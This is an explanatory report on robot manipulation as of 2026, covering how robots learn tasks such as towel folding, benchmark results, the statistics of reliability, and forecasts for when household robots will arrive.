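# When robots will handle everyday objects reliably, and whether more money can bring it sooner

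## What general manipulation is and how robots learn it

Robotic manipulation means using robots to grasp, turn, fold, join, cut or otherwise act on objects. Factories have used robots this way for more than sixty years. A typical factory arm repeats one motion on parts that arrive in the same place every time, inside a cell that engineers have cleared of anything unexpected. General manipulation means handling varied, unfamiliar objects in places not arranged for the robot, with few failures. A robot that could put away the dishes in a stranger's kitchen, day after day, would have this ability.

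For a factory arm, an engineer specifies the path of the gripper, and a controller uses geometry to convert the path into joint movements. If q stands for the joint angles and p for the position of the gripper, their rates of change obey ṗ = J(q)q̇, where J is a table of how far each joint moves the gripper. The controller solves this equation for the joint speeds many times a second. According to the tutorial *Robot Learning* (2025), the method suits controlled, static settings, but depends on an expert to define the path and performs worse when the surroundings contain something the equations leave out. The equation doesn't include the object being picked up, so if a part lies three centimetres to the left of its usual place, the gripper misses it unless an engineer has added a sensor and a rule for that case.

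Outside the factory, such cases are endless, and the physics is harder too. Once a gripper touches an object, friction determines whether the object sticks, slides or tips, and a modest error in the assumed friction can change which of these happens. A mug's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, but a crumpled towel needs far more because every patch of cloth can bend on its own. Much of the towel is also hidden under its own folds or behind the gripper. For these reasons, the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) treats laundry folding as the standard test of soft-object handling with two arms. Towels also differ in size, thickness and slipperiness, so success with one is weak evidence of success with the next.

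### Learning to fold a towel

Since nobody can write a rule for every state a towel can be in, most researchers now train robots on examples. The most common method is imitation learning, which trains a model to predict the action a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. The recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task while a computer stores its sensor readings and movements.

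Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) documents one such project from start to finish, with t-shirts instead of towels. The company, which hosts open AI models and datasets, used a robot with two arms and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. Thirty times a second, the system stored an image from each camera and sixteen numbers, one for each arm's seven joints and gripper. The robot had no force or touch sensors, but the wrist cameras partly made up for this by showing up close whether cloth was slipping in the gripper. An average demonstration lasted about 83 seconds and produced about 2,500 sets of images and numbers.

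The model receives the images, the joint angles and a written instruction, and outputs the next thirty sets of joint targets, enough for one second of motion. Suppose the gripper is above a corner of the towel, and the demonstrator turned the wrist by four degrees at that moment, but the untrained model predicts ten. In the simplest version of training, the program squares the difference and averages such errors over many moments. For each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them), it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. In symbols, training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average of ‖f_θ(o) − a‖² over all recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a. Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) explains that language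 models learn in much the same way, except that they predict the next piece of text.

Squared error works poorly when a task can be done well in several ways, because it trains the model to average them. If half the demonstrators fold the left side first and half the right, the average is a reach for the middle, which folds neither side. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) avoided this with flow matching. They trained the model on recorded actions mixed with random noise, and it learned which direction leads from the noise back to the actions. When the robot runs, the model starts from pure noise and reaches one coherent motion in ten small steps. Hugging Face's folding robot used π0 and its successor, π0.5.

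A model can have a low error on recorded moments and still be unable to fold a towel. Its training situations all come from demonstrations, but when it controls the robot alone, each situation results from its own earlier actions. If it grips the towel a centimetre from the corner, the first fold comes out slightly crooked and leaves a wrinkle that no demonstration contains. The next prediction is then less accurate, and the cloth ends up even less like anything in the data. Researchers call this compounding error. Towel folding is especially prone to it. *SimEX* (2026), a study of automated robotics research in simulation, lists three things that the result depends on: where the robot grasps the cloth, the path along which it drags it, and the error built up over successive folds.

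Learning from demonstrations can fail badly when there is little data. In *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning*, Qiu and Yu (2026) recorded 200 complete towel folds on two cheap arms, starting with the towel in random positions, and trained π0.5 on them. The robot failed in all 28 attempts, typically lifting the towel and then freezing. Qiu and Yu then collected 300 demonstrations in stages (grasp the towel, spread it flat, fold it from flat), and the robot succeeded in 7 of 28 attempts. The second set was also larger, so the improvement may not be due to staging alone, but Qiu and Yu plausibly suggest that the random starts produced more kinds of intermediate state than 200 recordings could cover. Hugging Face had far more data, but models trained on all 5,688 of its recordings also never managed to spread and fold a crumpled shirt. After further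 training on 1,200 recordings, chosen or newly made for their consistent technique, the best model managed it in 8 of 10 attempts and folded a shirt that already lay flat in 10 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to eight.

Researchers disagree about how best to limit compounding error. Most systems predict a "chunk" of actions at a time, as in the one-second sequences above. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) offers a mathematical argument that chunks keep errors from growing exponentially. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for most of the benefit, which is that the later actions in a chunk are based on an earlier observation, made when the robot had strayed less. In *Measuring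 the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into a robot's actions and found that neither finishing the chunk nor making a new prediction reliably shrank them. Goyal concludes that robots need separate training to recover from errors.

Learning to recover from mistakes requires recordings of things going wrong. Hugging Face's operators watched the model run, took over when it failed, and recorded how they corrected it. This method adds data for the situations the model handles badly, but it can't begin until there is a model to watch. A theoretical result in the 2025 paper on chunking offers a way to start earlier. Under the paper's assumptions, demonstrators can add random disturbances to their own movements from the start, and training on the resulting data teaches the model to recover.

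### What each kind of recording contains

Teleoperation produces the data closest to what the robot will do in use, because the robot can carry out every recorded command. Its drawbacks, according to Potter, are that each hour of data requires both a robot and a person, the controls are clumsy, and the operator often cannot feel the object. Most teleoperation data include images and joint positions but not force or touch, because of the equipment chosen. RH20T, a dataset that Davison describes in *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, contains more than 110,000 robot sequences with force, touch and sound, for tasks such as plugging in a cable or cutting vegetables.

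Hand-held recorders let people record demonstrations without a robot. A person does the task with a camera-equipped gripper like the robot's, and the device records the camera's view, the gripper's path and how far it opens. It doesn't record commands for the arm's joints, so software has to calculate them for whichever arm will do the work. That arm may not be able to reach everywhere the person's hand went.

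Wearable recorders leave the person's hands free and measure the body instead. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of video aligned with sensor recordings of the wearer's whole-body motion, finger movement and touch. The recordings are detailed, but they again lack robot commands because the person uses a hand rather than a gripper.

Egocentric video, meaning video from a camera worn by someone doing a task, is the cheapest of these to collect. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, and she sold herself to the robots"), reports on a Chinese garment factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan (under two dollars) an hour to wear a head camera during their normal shifts. The video shows what the hands did and in what order, but not how hard they pressed. Some collections add tracking to supply some of the missing information. NVIDIA's Human-1M, for example,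 pairs the video with continuous head and hand positions, and the chipmaker released 100,000 hours of it in November 2026. O'Shei points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026) that video of human hands still contains no information about joint torques, touch or the motor limits of any particular robot.

In simulation a program calculates the physics, so everything about the scene is available, including joint commands, contact forces and the position of every point of the cloth. This takes computing time, and the program gets some of the real world's physics wrong. Hugging Face ruled out simulation for t-shirts because it could not faithfully reproduce how fabric crumples and slides. *SoftMimicGen* (2026), which generates simulated demonstrations with soft objects, does include towels. In two of its tasks a robot makes a single fold in a towel that is already flat,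 and in a third a humanoid robot spreads out a crumpled one.

Trial-and-error learning, or reinforcement learning, needs no demonstrator. The robot attempts the task, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The recordings contain the robot's own commands and sensor readings, including those from failed attempts, but no demonstration of how to succeed. An untrained robot may therefore need an enormous number of attempts, and on a real robot, someone or something must reset the scene after each one. Robots have also had trouble learning to handle cloth through practice. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), a study of robot self-improvement, towel folding never became reliable because the grippers missed a corner or lost one while carrying the cloth.

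Deployment data are recordings made by robots while they do paid work. They contain the same signals as teleoperation data, along with the ordinary mishaps of a real workplace, and the customer helps cover the cost of collecting them. But the robots must already work well enough for someone to pay for them.

### Robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks, so it doesn't have to learn a task such as folding towels from recordings of that task alone. Many start from a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text on the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Adding robot actions as an output makes it a vision-language-action model. The web data help it recognise a towel and connect the word "fold" with a result, but they contain little information about how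 firmly to pinch the cloth.

π0 shows how the parts fit together. Black and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, took a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and attached a smaller network of 300 million to produce the actions. Then came pretraining, the first, broad stage: about 10,000 hours of the company's own robot recordings, covering 68 tasks on seven types of robot, together with an open collection from 22 robots. Post-training, the later stage, used carefully chosen recordings of the task at hand, such as folding laundry. Black and colleagues give a reason for keeping both. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes and so teach little about recovering from them, while the broad data contain plenty of mistakes and recoveries but also a good deal of clumsy work.

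Developers pretrain models in the hope of transfer, which means that a model uses what it learned from one source, body, place or task in another. Davison reports an example from Karl Pertsch, an organiser of the open collection that π0 used. One robot's own recordings contained no Coke can, but it picked one up after training that included other robots' recordings of Coke cans. Zero-shot performance is more demanding, because the model must succeed in a place, or with an object or task, for which it had no training data from any source. If zero-shot performance were reliable, nobody would have to record every kitchen and every towel. Where it is not, developers need more recordings for each new setting.

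### One recorder and many

Much of the text needed to train language models already existed. Potter cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the stock of good, accessible text, compared with the roughly 300 billion used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model. A computer can also copy a lifetime of writing in moments. Robotics has no comparable stock. The difference between the data used to train language models and the data that exists for robots is called the data gap, and one estimate puts it at 100,000 years. How much of that gap robotics must close depends partly on whether robot models follow a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, model size or computing used.

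A person who folds towels for an hour produces an hour of recording, however much money is spent. Practice can fit more towels into that hour, and better equipment can reduce the share of the recording that is wasted, but both soon reach a limit. The number of people recording at once has no such limit. The usable hours in a dataset equal the number of people recording, times the hours each one works, times the share of the recordings that is good enough to keep. Money increases this total mainly by adding people.

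Hugging Face collected its 131 hours on eight robots in parallel, or about 16 hours per robot, but the work took several weeks including practice and repairs. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of human video within two years from up to 600,000 people, 易 reports, which is about 17 hours per person if all of them take part. In the United States, the startup Memories.ai has opened a platform that pays gig workers for first-person video, and its customers include three leading AI laboratories, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026).

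A dataset can grow quickly even if each recorder is slow, because many can work at once. But the recordings that are easiest to multiply don't include data on force, touch or robot commands, and a million hours of similar sewing may teach a robot little more than a thousand would. Can enough recorders working in parallel supply what general manipulation needs, or must some of the work happen in sequence, however much anyone spends?

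## What robots can and cannot handle in 2026

The broadest public survey of robot abilities is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February report from the research group Epoch AI. It grades eleven manipulation tasks, each by the best robot Rivière and Denain could find, whatever its shape. It excludes robots that follow a script or are steered by a person.

They used five grades. "Early research stage" means robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means robots do most of what the task requires with reasonable reliability in a controlled setting, so a company could consider using them. "Pilot deployment" is real use within a limited area or role, and "production deployment" is commercial use with proven economic value. The grades for eight of the tasks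 are below.

| Task | Grade, February 2026 | Success | Speed | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Production deployment | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human or faster | Wide range of goods, in a fixed workplace |
| Sorting parcels | Validated in lab | About 95% over one uncut hour | About 4 times slower than a person | None |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on t-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans, 99.4% on napkins | 5 to 20 times slower for most items; napkins at 60% of human speed | New homes and new items |
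| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | No overall rate; often fails on the first try | Slow; videos run at up to 10 times real speed | New homes and new items |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot had done the whole job | Dishwasher loading about 40% slower | Some counter cleaning in new homes |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | No attempt at the whole job; 100% on four rigid connectors in the open | 27 seconds per rigid connector | None inside a case |
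| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear | Sandwich 2.5 times slower | None |
| Assembling furniture | Early research stage | Fragments only | No figure | None |

Only warehouse picking reached the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes goods from storage pods and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip for items as different as a book and a bag of Skittles. It works in a zone without people and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. These robots handle varied objects with few failures, which meets two of the three requirements for general manipulation. They don't meet the third, working in places that haven't been arranged for them, because the companies arrange the workplace around the robot.

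The laundry results show how hard it is to combine high volume with wide variety. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Physical Intelligence's robots handled much more variety, folding t-shirts, towels, shirts and jeans. Its π0.6 model also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, but nobody had yet shown this variety at DYNA's volume.

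Bedroom tidying earned its grade mostly because robots could do it in homes they had not been trained in. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from around 104 homes, and in new homes it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the test homes themselves. Kitchen cleaning ranked lower because no robot had combined all the tasks involved. Figure's humanoid loaded plates and glasses into a dishwasher but no cutlery, while Physical Intelligence's robots wiped counters and cleaned a greasy pan. No one had tested such robots on dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher.

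The other low grades partly reflect how demanding the tasks are. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, but those sockets are easy to reach, unlike the ones inside a PC case. Chefs use a robot called Zippy to cook meat, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. Epoch AI's cooking task also required a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted. In furniture assembly, the closest attempt was a Berkeley robot that held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

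Slowness is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and few people would mind if their laundry took half an hour to fold while they were out. Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main bottleneck.

The Humanoid Olympic Games show the difference between doing a task and doing it reliably. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed the Games' 15 household tasks in September 2025 and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 within months, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026). Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on the company's Olympic tasks at about 52%. Holson was impressed, but warned that a different table, light or sock might make the robot fail.

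### Independent tests

Most of the success rates above come from the companies that built the robots. Outside tests have produced much lower rates. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) trained ten robot models on 100 demonstrations per task and gave each model ten attempts at each of 18 tasks, using three types of two-armed robot. Evaluators restored a recorded starting layout before every attempt, and three judges scored the results double-blind. The best model, π0.5, completed 12.8% of its attempts. It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts and stood bottles upright in five of ten, but never plugged in a charger or hung up the mugs.

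Expert teleoperators, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice, completed every attempt with the same robots. A beginner would have done worse, but the experts' success shows that the arms and grippers were good enough for these tasks and that the limitation was the models controlling them.

RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks, twelve of which test how well a model performs when the scene changes. When Chen and colleagues varied the background, lighting, clutter and objects, the leading model's average score fell from 22.0 to 1.6 out of 100. π0.5's score fell less, from 20.9 to 5.8.

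Scores in the simulated tasks have since risen quickly. On 3 July 2026 the best model succeeded 8.8% of the time, against 76% for human teleoperators. By 10 September the best robot model had reached 19.3%, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported 22.5% in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they had not fine-tuned for robots. In October, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reported a 51.6% success rate when Astra controlled the robot by writing short programs that checked their own results. That was about 19 points above the best entry on the public leaderboard.

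When Astra chose each movement directly, it did well on tasks that depend on understanding an instruction, such as arranging blocks to solve an equation, but it succeeded in only 4% of attempts at precision tasks. It never inserted a set of tubes, a task the best robot model completed 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms, where its unsafe movements damaged equipment.

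In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a larger physical test of nine general-purpose models on six RoboDojo tasks. The best models earned 45% to 48% of the available points on average. They stacked bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but most other attempts ended with the task partly done. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't continue for long on this test, because one more doubling would almost reach the maximum.

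The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) sets 100 longer household tasks in simulated houses. Entrants can train on 1,950 hours of teleoperated demonstrations, which last almost six minutes on average. They may not combine the best results of several runs, and the organisers rerun the top entries on hidden versions of the tasks. He, Ye and colleagues took second place by completing 41.2% of the hidden attempts (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026). The winners of the 2025 contest, which had half as many tasks, completed 11.2% of attempts on its public versions. They entered again in 2026 and raised their partial-credit score on the original 50 tasks from 0.260 to 0.371, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). They came ninth, completing 27.3% of all attempts on the public versions.

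Hidden versions of the tasks matter because a team can tune its system to the public ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, describes a system that completed 45.4% of the public attempts and 32.05% of the hidden ones. Because of a memory limit, the team had to submit it with a much smaller coordinating model. But the team's action model, run without a coordinator, also fell from 40.6% to about 31%, so the smaller coordinator probably explains little of the drop. The team had chosen a model and settings separately for each task, and some of those choices may have suited only the public versions. He and colleagues, whose own evaluation gave 40.9%, had no such drop.

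In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) used no fixed tasks. They had evaluators at seven universities and institutes run pairs of models on real robots and compare them, in more than 600 paired episodes. Such a tournament needs fewer expensive tests than scoring every model on every task, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out, and makes it harder to tune a model to the test. But it depends on conscientious volunteers, and some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. It also only ranks the models, so the top one may still fail most of the time.

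### Why the percentages do not compare

A company's 95% and RoboDojo's 12.8% can both be accurate, because they measure different things. One difference is whether the figure counts whole tasks or parts of them. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's goals that the robot has met. On the task of putting food into storage, the Shanghai system had a Q-score of 0.84 but finished the job in only one of ten attempts. The completion rate may matter more to the kitchen's owner. Leet and colleagues also gave partial credit, counting each stage a robot reached even if it later undid that work.

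The setting can affect a robot's success as much as the model does. π0.5 stood bottles upright in half of its RoboDojo attempts, after training on demonstrations of that task. In the test by Leet and colleagues, the general-purpose models stood at least one bottle upright in only 6 of 180 attempts. Those models had no such training, and the bottles were so far from the robot that its arms were almost fully stretched. Neither result is much of a guide to how well robots would handle bottles in someone's kitchen.

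Time limits and second tries also change the result. Leet and colleagues stopped each attempt after 40 actions, and they think more actions would almost certainly have raised the completion rates. They cite an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could also write programs, and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups. But the attempts cost tens of dollars and took tens of minutes, which is too long for an everyday task like putting the cap on a pen.

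When Vulcan calls a person to deal with an awkward item, the warehouse keeps running, and a company could reasonably leave that item out of its failure rate. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, though many unusual situations required a teleoperator. The Shanghai team counted any human takeover as a failure, and some commercial robots would look considerably worse by that standard.

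Videos are even weaker evidence, because the company chooses which attempt to show. Figure's hour-long video of parcel sorting is unusually good evidence because it is uncut, but it shows only one workstation on one day.

### Which grades would change

None of these independent results would justify raising the grade for a whole task as Rivière and Denain defined it. Epoch AI graded physical robots, but the gains in BEHAVIOR and most of the gains in RoboDojo are in simulation. Most of the physical results fall well short of reasonable reliability.

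Cooking has improved the most. The Shanghai team's robot prepared cucumbers in 13 of 20 real attempts, and a longer-running version of the system has made more than a hundred cups of pour-over coffee. In simulation, the system cooked hot dogs in ten of ten attempts, bacon in two and pizza in none. The lowest grade still seems right, because Epoch AI's task also includes pasta, salad and learning new recipes from a few demonstrations. A lenient grader might raise cooking to "significant limits in lab".

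Laundry would be better rated as two tasks. In February, robots were folding towels and napkins for paying clients, which meets the definition of a pilot deployment and arguably of production. Folding mixed clothing should stay at "validated in lab", since the evidence for commercial use covers only simple, uniform items.

The grade for bedroom tidying now looks slightly too high. After the Shanghai team gave it 200 demonstrations of each of 12 tabletop tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 26.7% of attempts overall, compared with 57.9% for the team's own model. π0.5 arranged cosmetics in 12 of 20 attempts but retrieved an object from a drawer in only 2. The robots and tasks differed from those in Physical Intelligence's demonstrations, so these findings don't refute the company's results, but they suggest that the ability is fragile outside the company's own set-up.

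Parcel sorting is the closest to advancing. It would count as a pilot deployment if a working site matched Figure's demonstration. Cable connection and furniture assembly are further off because both require precision, and the RoboDojo results on precision are poor. A robot that can't plug in a charger on an open table is unlikely to connect a cable inside a computer case.

### What reliability requires

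Most useful jobs have many steps, and a failure at any one of them can ruin the job. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A robot that is 99% reliable at each step completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes it about 99% of the time. At 90% per step, which looks impressive on any single step, the robot completes the task only 35% of the time.

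*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a humanoid robot searched several rooms, cleared a doorway and moved a couch to find a hidden object. While preparing, the developers calculated that the full sequence would succeed less than half the time even if every behaviour worked 90% of the time, which was not the case. The final run succeeded, probably because the team had carefully arranged and tested the starting conditions, but it is hard to tell from the video alone how unlikely success was.

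The formula underestimates success if the robot can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose each of ten steps works 90% of the time on the first try, and a second try works just as often. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole task 90% instead of 35%. But second tries are often much less successful than first ones, because whatever caused the first failure is still there. After its coffee robot missed a grasp on the paper filter, the Shanghai team returned it to an earlier position and let the same model try again. The robot completed one filter-handling step in 14 of 100 attempts and the other in 8. With a small added network that took the failed attempt into account, it completed them in 94 and 82.

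The ten-step task in the example succeeds about 41% of the time if second tries work 14% of the time, and about 94% of the time if they work 94% of the time. Learning to recover can therefore help more than a modest improvement in first attempts. It doesn't help with irreversible mistakes, such as when a robot in Leet and colleagues' test squeezed a pen lid and shot it out of reach.

How reliable a robot must be depends on how often it works and how bad a failure is. A kitchen robot that puts away 50 items a day would fail about every other day if it handled 99% of items correctly, and about every three weeks at 99.9%. The owner might tolerate either rate if a failure meant a spoon in the wrong drawer, but not if it meant a broken glass.

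Proving such a rate takes many trials. A robot with a true failure rate of f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of completing n independent trials without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3,000, or 100 robot-hours without a failure at two minutes per trial. If the robot fails once, the requirement rises to about 4,750 trials, or 158 hours.

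Most published tests are far smaller. Hugging Face's robot succeeded with flat shirts in all ten attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. DYNA's run of 850 napkins is much stronger evidence, but its 99.4% success rate implies about five failures, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. RoboDojo's 180 attempts per model are plenty to distinguish a 12.8% success rate from a human's 100%, but too few to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

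Fifty robots could finish the 100 hours of testing in two hours, so more money can shorten the testing, although someone has to reset the scene between trials. Three thousand successes with one towel on one table establish the failure rate only for that towel on that table. To support a claim about homes in general, the trials have to cover many homes, with different rooms, lighting and laundry. If the developer then retrains the model, the trials have to be repeated, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded.

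## What forecasters predict, and for which event

Two prominent roboticists have made forecasts that seem opposed, but both could be right because they predict different events. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine gave a median estimate of five years until a robot can run a household on its own. Levine is a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, whose cleaning robots are in millions of homes, predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". A robot with two simple grippers might do most of the housework and still be far clumsier than a person.

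Forecasts about robots in everyday life refer to at least five different events. "First sale" means anyone can order a robot built for housework, even if it does the work badly. "One useful chore" means a robot does a single job well enough that a customer wants the robot to do it. "Most chores unsupervised," the event closest to general manipulation, means a robot does the bulk of a household's work, in homes it has never been in, with no remote operator. "Human-level dexterity" means a robot's hands can do what a person's hands can do. "Wide ownership" means a large share of households have a robot. The events need not happen in this order; wide ownership could come before human-level dexterity if millions of people bought robots with clumsy hands.

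Dates for these events come from people with very different methods and interests. Metaculus, a forecasting site, combines its users' predictions into one estimate, while users of Manifold bet play money. Brooks has scored his own predictions every year since 2018 and updated the list in July 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Benjie Holson, who devised the Humanoid Olympic Games, gave Scientific American a new estimate after robots passed most of his tests. Fortune (2026) reports Elon Musk's target for Tesla's Optimus robot and forecasts from Bank of America. The World Economic Forum's *Domestic chores could be done by robots 40% of the time* (2023) describes an older study in which AI experts judged 17 household tasks.

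| Event | Forecaster | Made or read | What exactly would happen | Date or chance | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | Musk, in Fortune | March 2026 | Tesla sells Optimus to the public | End of 2027 | Company target |
| First sale | Metaculus | 20 Oct 2025 | US consumers can get a Tesla robot | May 2029 (July 2027 to June 2033) | None |
| First sale | Metaculus | 21 July 2026 | A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video costs under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% | Cheap Chinese robots; progress in learning from video |
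| One useful chore | Levine, in Patel | 2025 | A robot does something people really want done | Hopes for one or two years | Narrow tasks can come out early |
| One useful chore | Manifold | 9 May 2026 | A robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house before 2029 | 73% | None |
| Most chores | Levine, in Patel | 2025 | A robot runs a house alone | Median of five years | The main ideas exist but need combining |
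| Most chores | Metaculus | 4 Nov 2025 | Someone develops a reliable, general household robot | April 2032 (March 2029 to Dec 2037) | None |
| Most chores | Manifold | 16 Dec 2025 | The same, before 2030 | 49% | None |
| Most chores | Holson, in Scientific American | 2026 | Home robots | At least six years | Reliability takes long after a first success |
| Dexterity | Metaculus | 13 June 2026 | Robots on sale can build a PC alone | Aug 2030 | Standard parts help; millimetre precision hinders |
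| Dexterity | Metaculus | 5 Dec 2026 | General-purpose robots can build a small house alone | Aug 2032 | None |
| Dexterity | Brooks | 2018, kept in 2026 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hopes | Little change in widely used hands for 40 years |
| Wide ownership | Metaculus | 22 Oct 2025 | Companies sell humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031 | 3.47 million | None |
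| Wide ownership | Fortune | March 2026 | Household humanoids | 2040s | Warehouses and factories come first |

The dates in brackets mark the middle half of the Metaculus forecast. For a household robot, users saw a 25% chance of success before March 2029 and a 25% chance that it would take until after 2037. The table also mixes medians (Levine's five years), minimums (Holson's six years and Brooks's "not before" dates) and a target (Musk's date). A forecast with a median of 2030 is compatible with one that gives 2030 as the earliest date.

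### First sales and first useful chores

The date of a first sale depends heavily on what a company is willing to ship. Metaculus users expected Tesla to reach consumers about a year and a half later than Musk's target, and gave it an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027. Musk has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow". Even an early sale might show little about general manipulation because, according to Brooks, the humanoid companies' current plans for customers' homes all rely on a person steering the robot remotely.

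The forecast that has moved most is the one for the robot costing under $20,000. Its probability rose from 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, but the number of forecasters also grew from about 70 to 112, so the newcomers may account for part of the rise. Many robots already sell for less than $20,000. Forecasters are left to estimate whether one of them can learn new tasks from video, and how strictly the site will judge that it has. If the site is lenient, a robot that learned to stack cups by watching someone might count, even if it were not much help around the house.

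Robots already do one useful chore for paying customers. By February 2026, within six months of Levine's interview, DYNA Robotics' machines had folded towels for ten commercial clients. Levine cares more about when robots start doing useful work than about any final date, because a working robot can collect experience and improve. But these robots folded uniform towels in businesses, and there is no equally good evidence of robots doing a chore in private homes.

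Manifold's coffee question is closer to household conditions. It uses a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and the ingredients, and make a cup of coffee. Only 22 people had traded on the question by May 2026, so its 73% forecast is a rough guide. A robot could also pass with one good run after many bad ones, so passing wouldn't show that it is reliable enough for a household that wants coffee every morning.

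### Most chores without supervision

Levine's final goal is a robot whose owner tells it once that dinner is at six and laundry day is Saturday. The robot then works for six months or a year, checking in each Monday about the shopping and looking up for itself how to make an unfamiliar salad. Levine was reluctant to date this, so Patel had to narrow the answer down, first to less than ten years and then to a median of five. Levine had just said that a single-digit number of years was reasonable "if we're a bit lucky" and the work went to plan, which sounds more like a hopeful case than a median. He also declined to estimate what share of all physical work robots would be doing by then.

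Patel suggested that home robots might follow self-driving cars, which gave impressive demonstrations years before the public could use them. Levine gave three reasons the delay might be shorter for robots. Machines perceive the world far better than they did in 2009, when Google began its driving project. A robot that misfolds a shirt can try again, whereas a car often can't undo its mistake. Current models also have enough common sense to infer from a slippery-floor sign that someone could fall. These are good reasons, but they don't establish how much shorter the delay would be. They also apply less well to tasks where a mistake could injure someone, such as carrying a pan of hot oil, than to laundry.

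Holson uses the same comparison to reach a later date. Google's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, or 2032 at the earliest. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, expects a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade, until around 2035, because both the hardware and the AI models need to improve.

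Metaculus users' median forecast was April 2032, between Levine's and Jonas's predictions, when 53 users had made forecasts. If the probability rises evenly between the dates in the table, they gave about a 32% chance that such a robot would arrive before 2030. Six weeks later, traders in Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* put the chance at 49%. The two sites have different users and criteria, so the gap doesn't show how much they disagree about robots. The Metaculus figure is more than a year old, and the probability on the $20,000 question has risen since then, which suggests that Metaculus users would now choose an earlier date.

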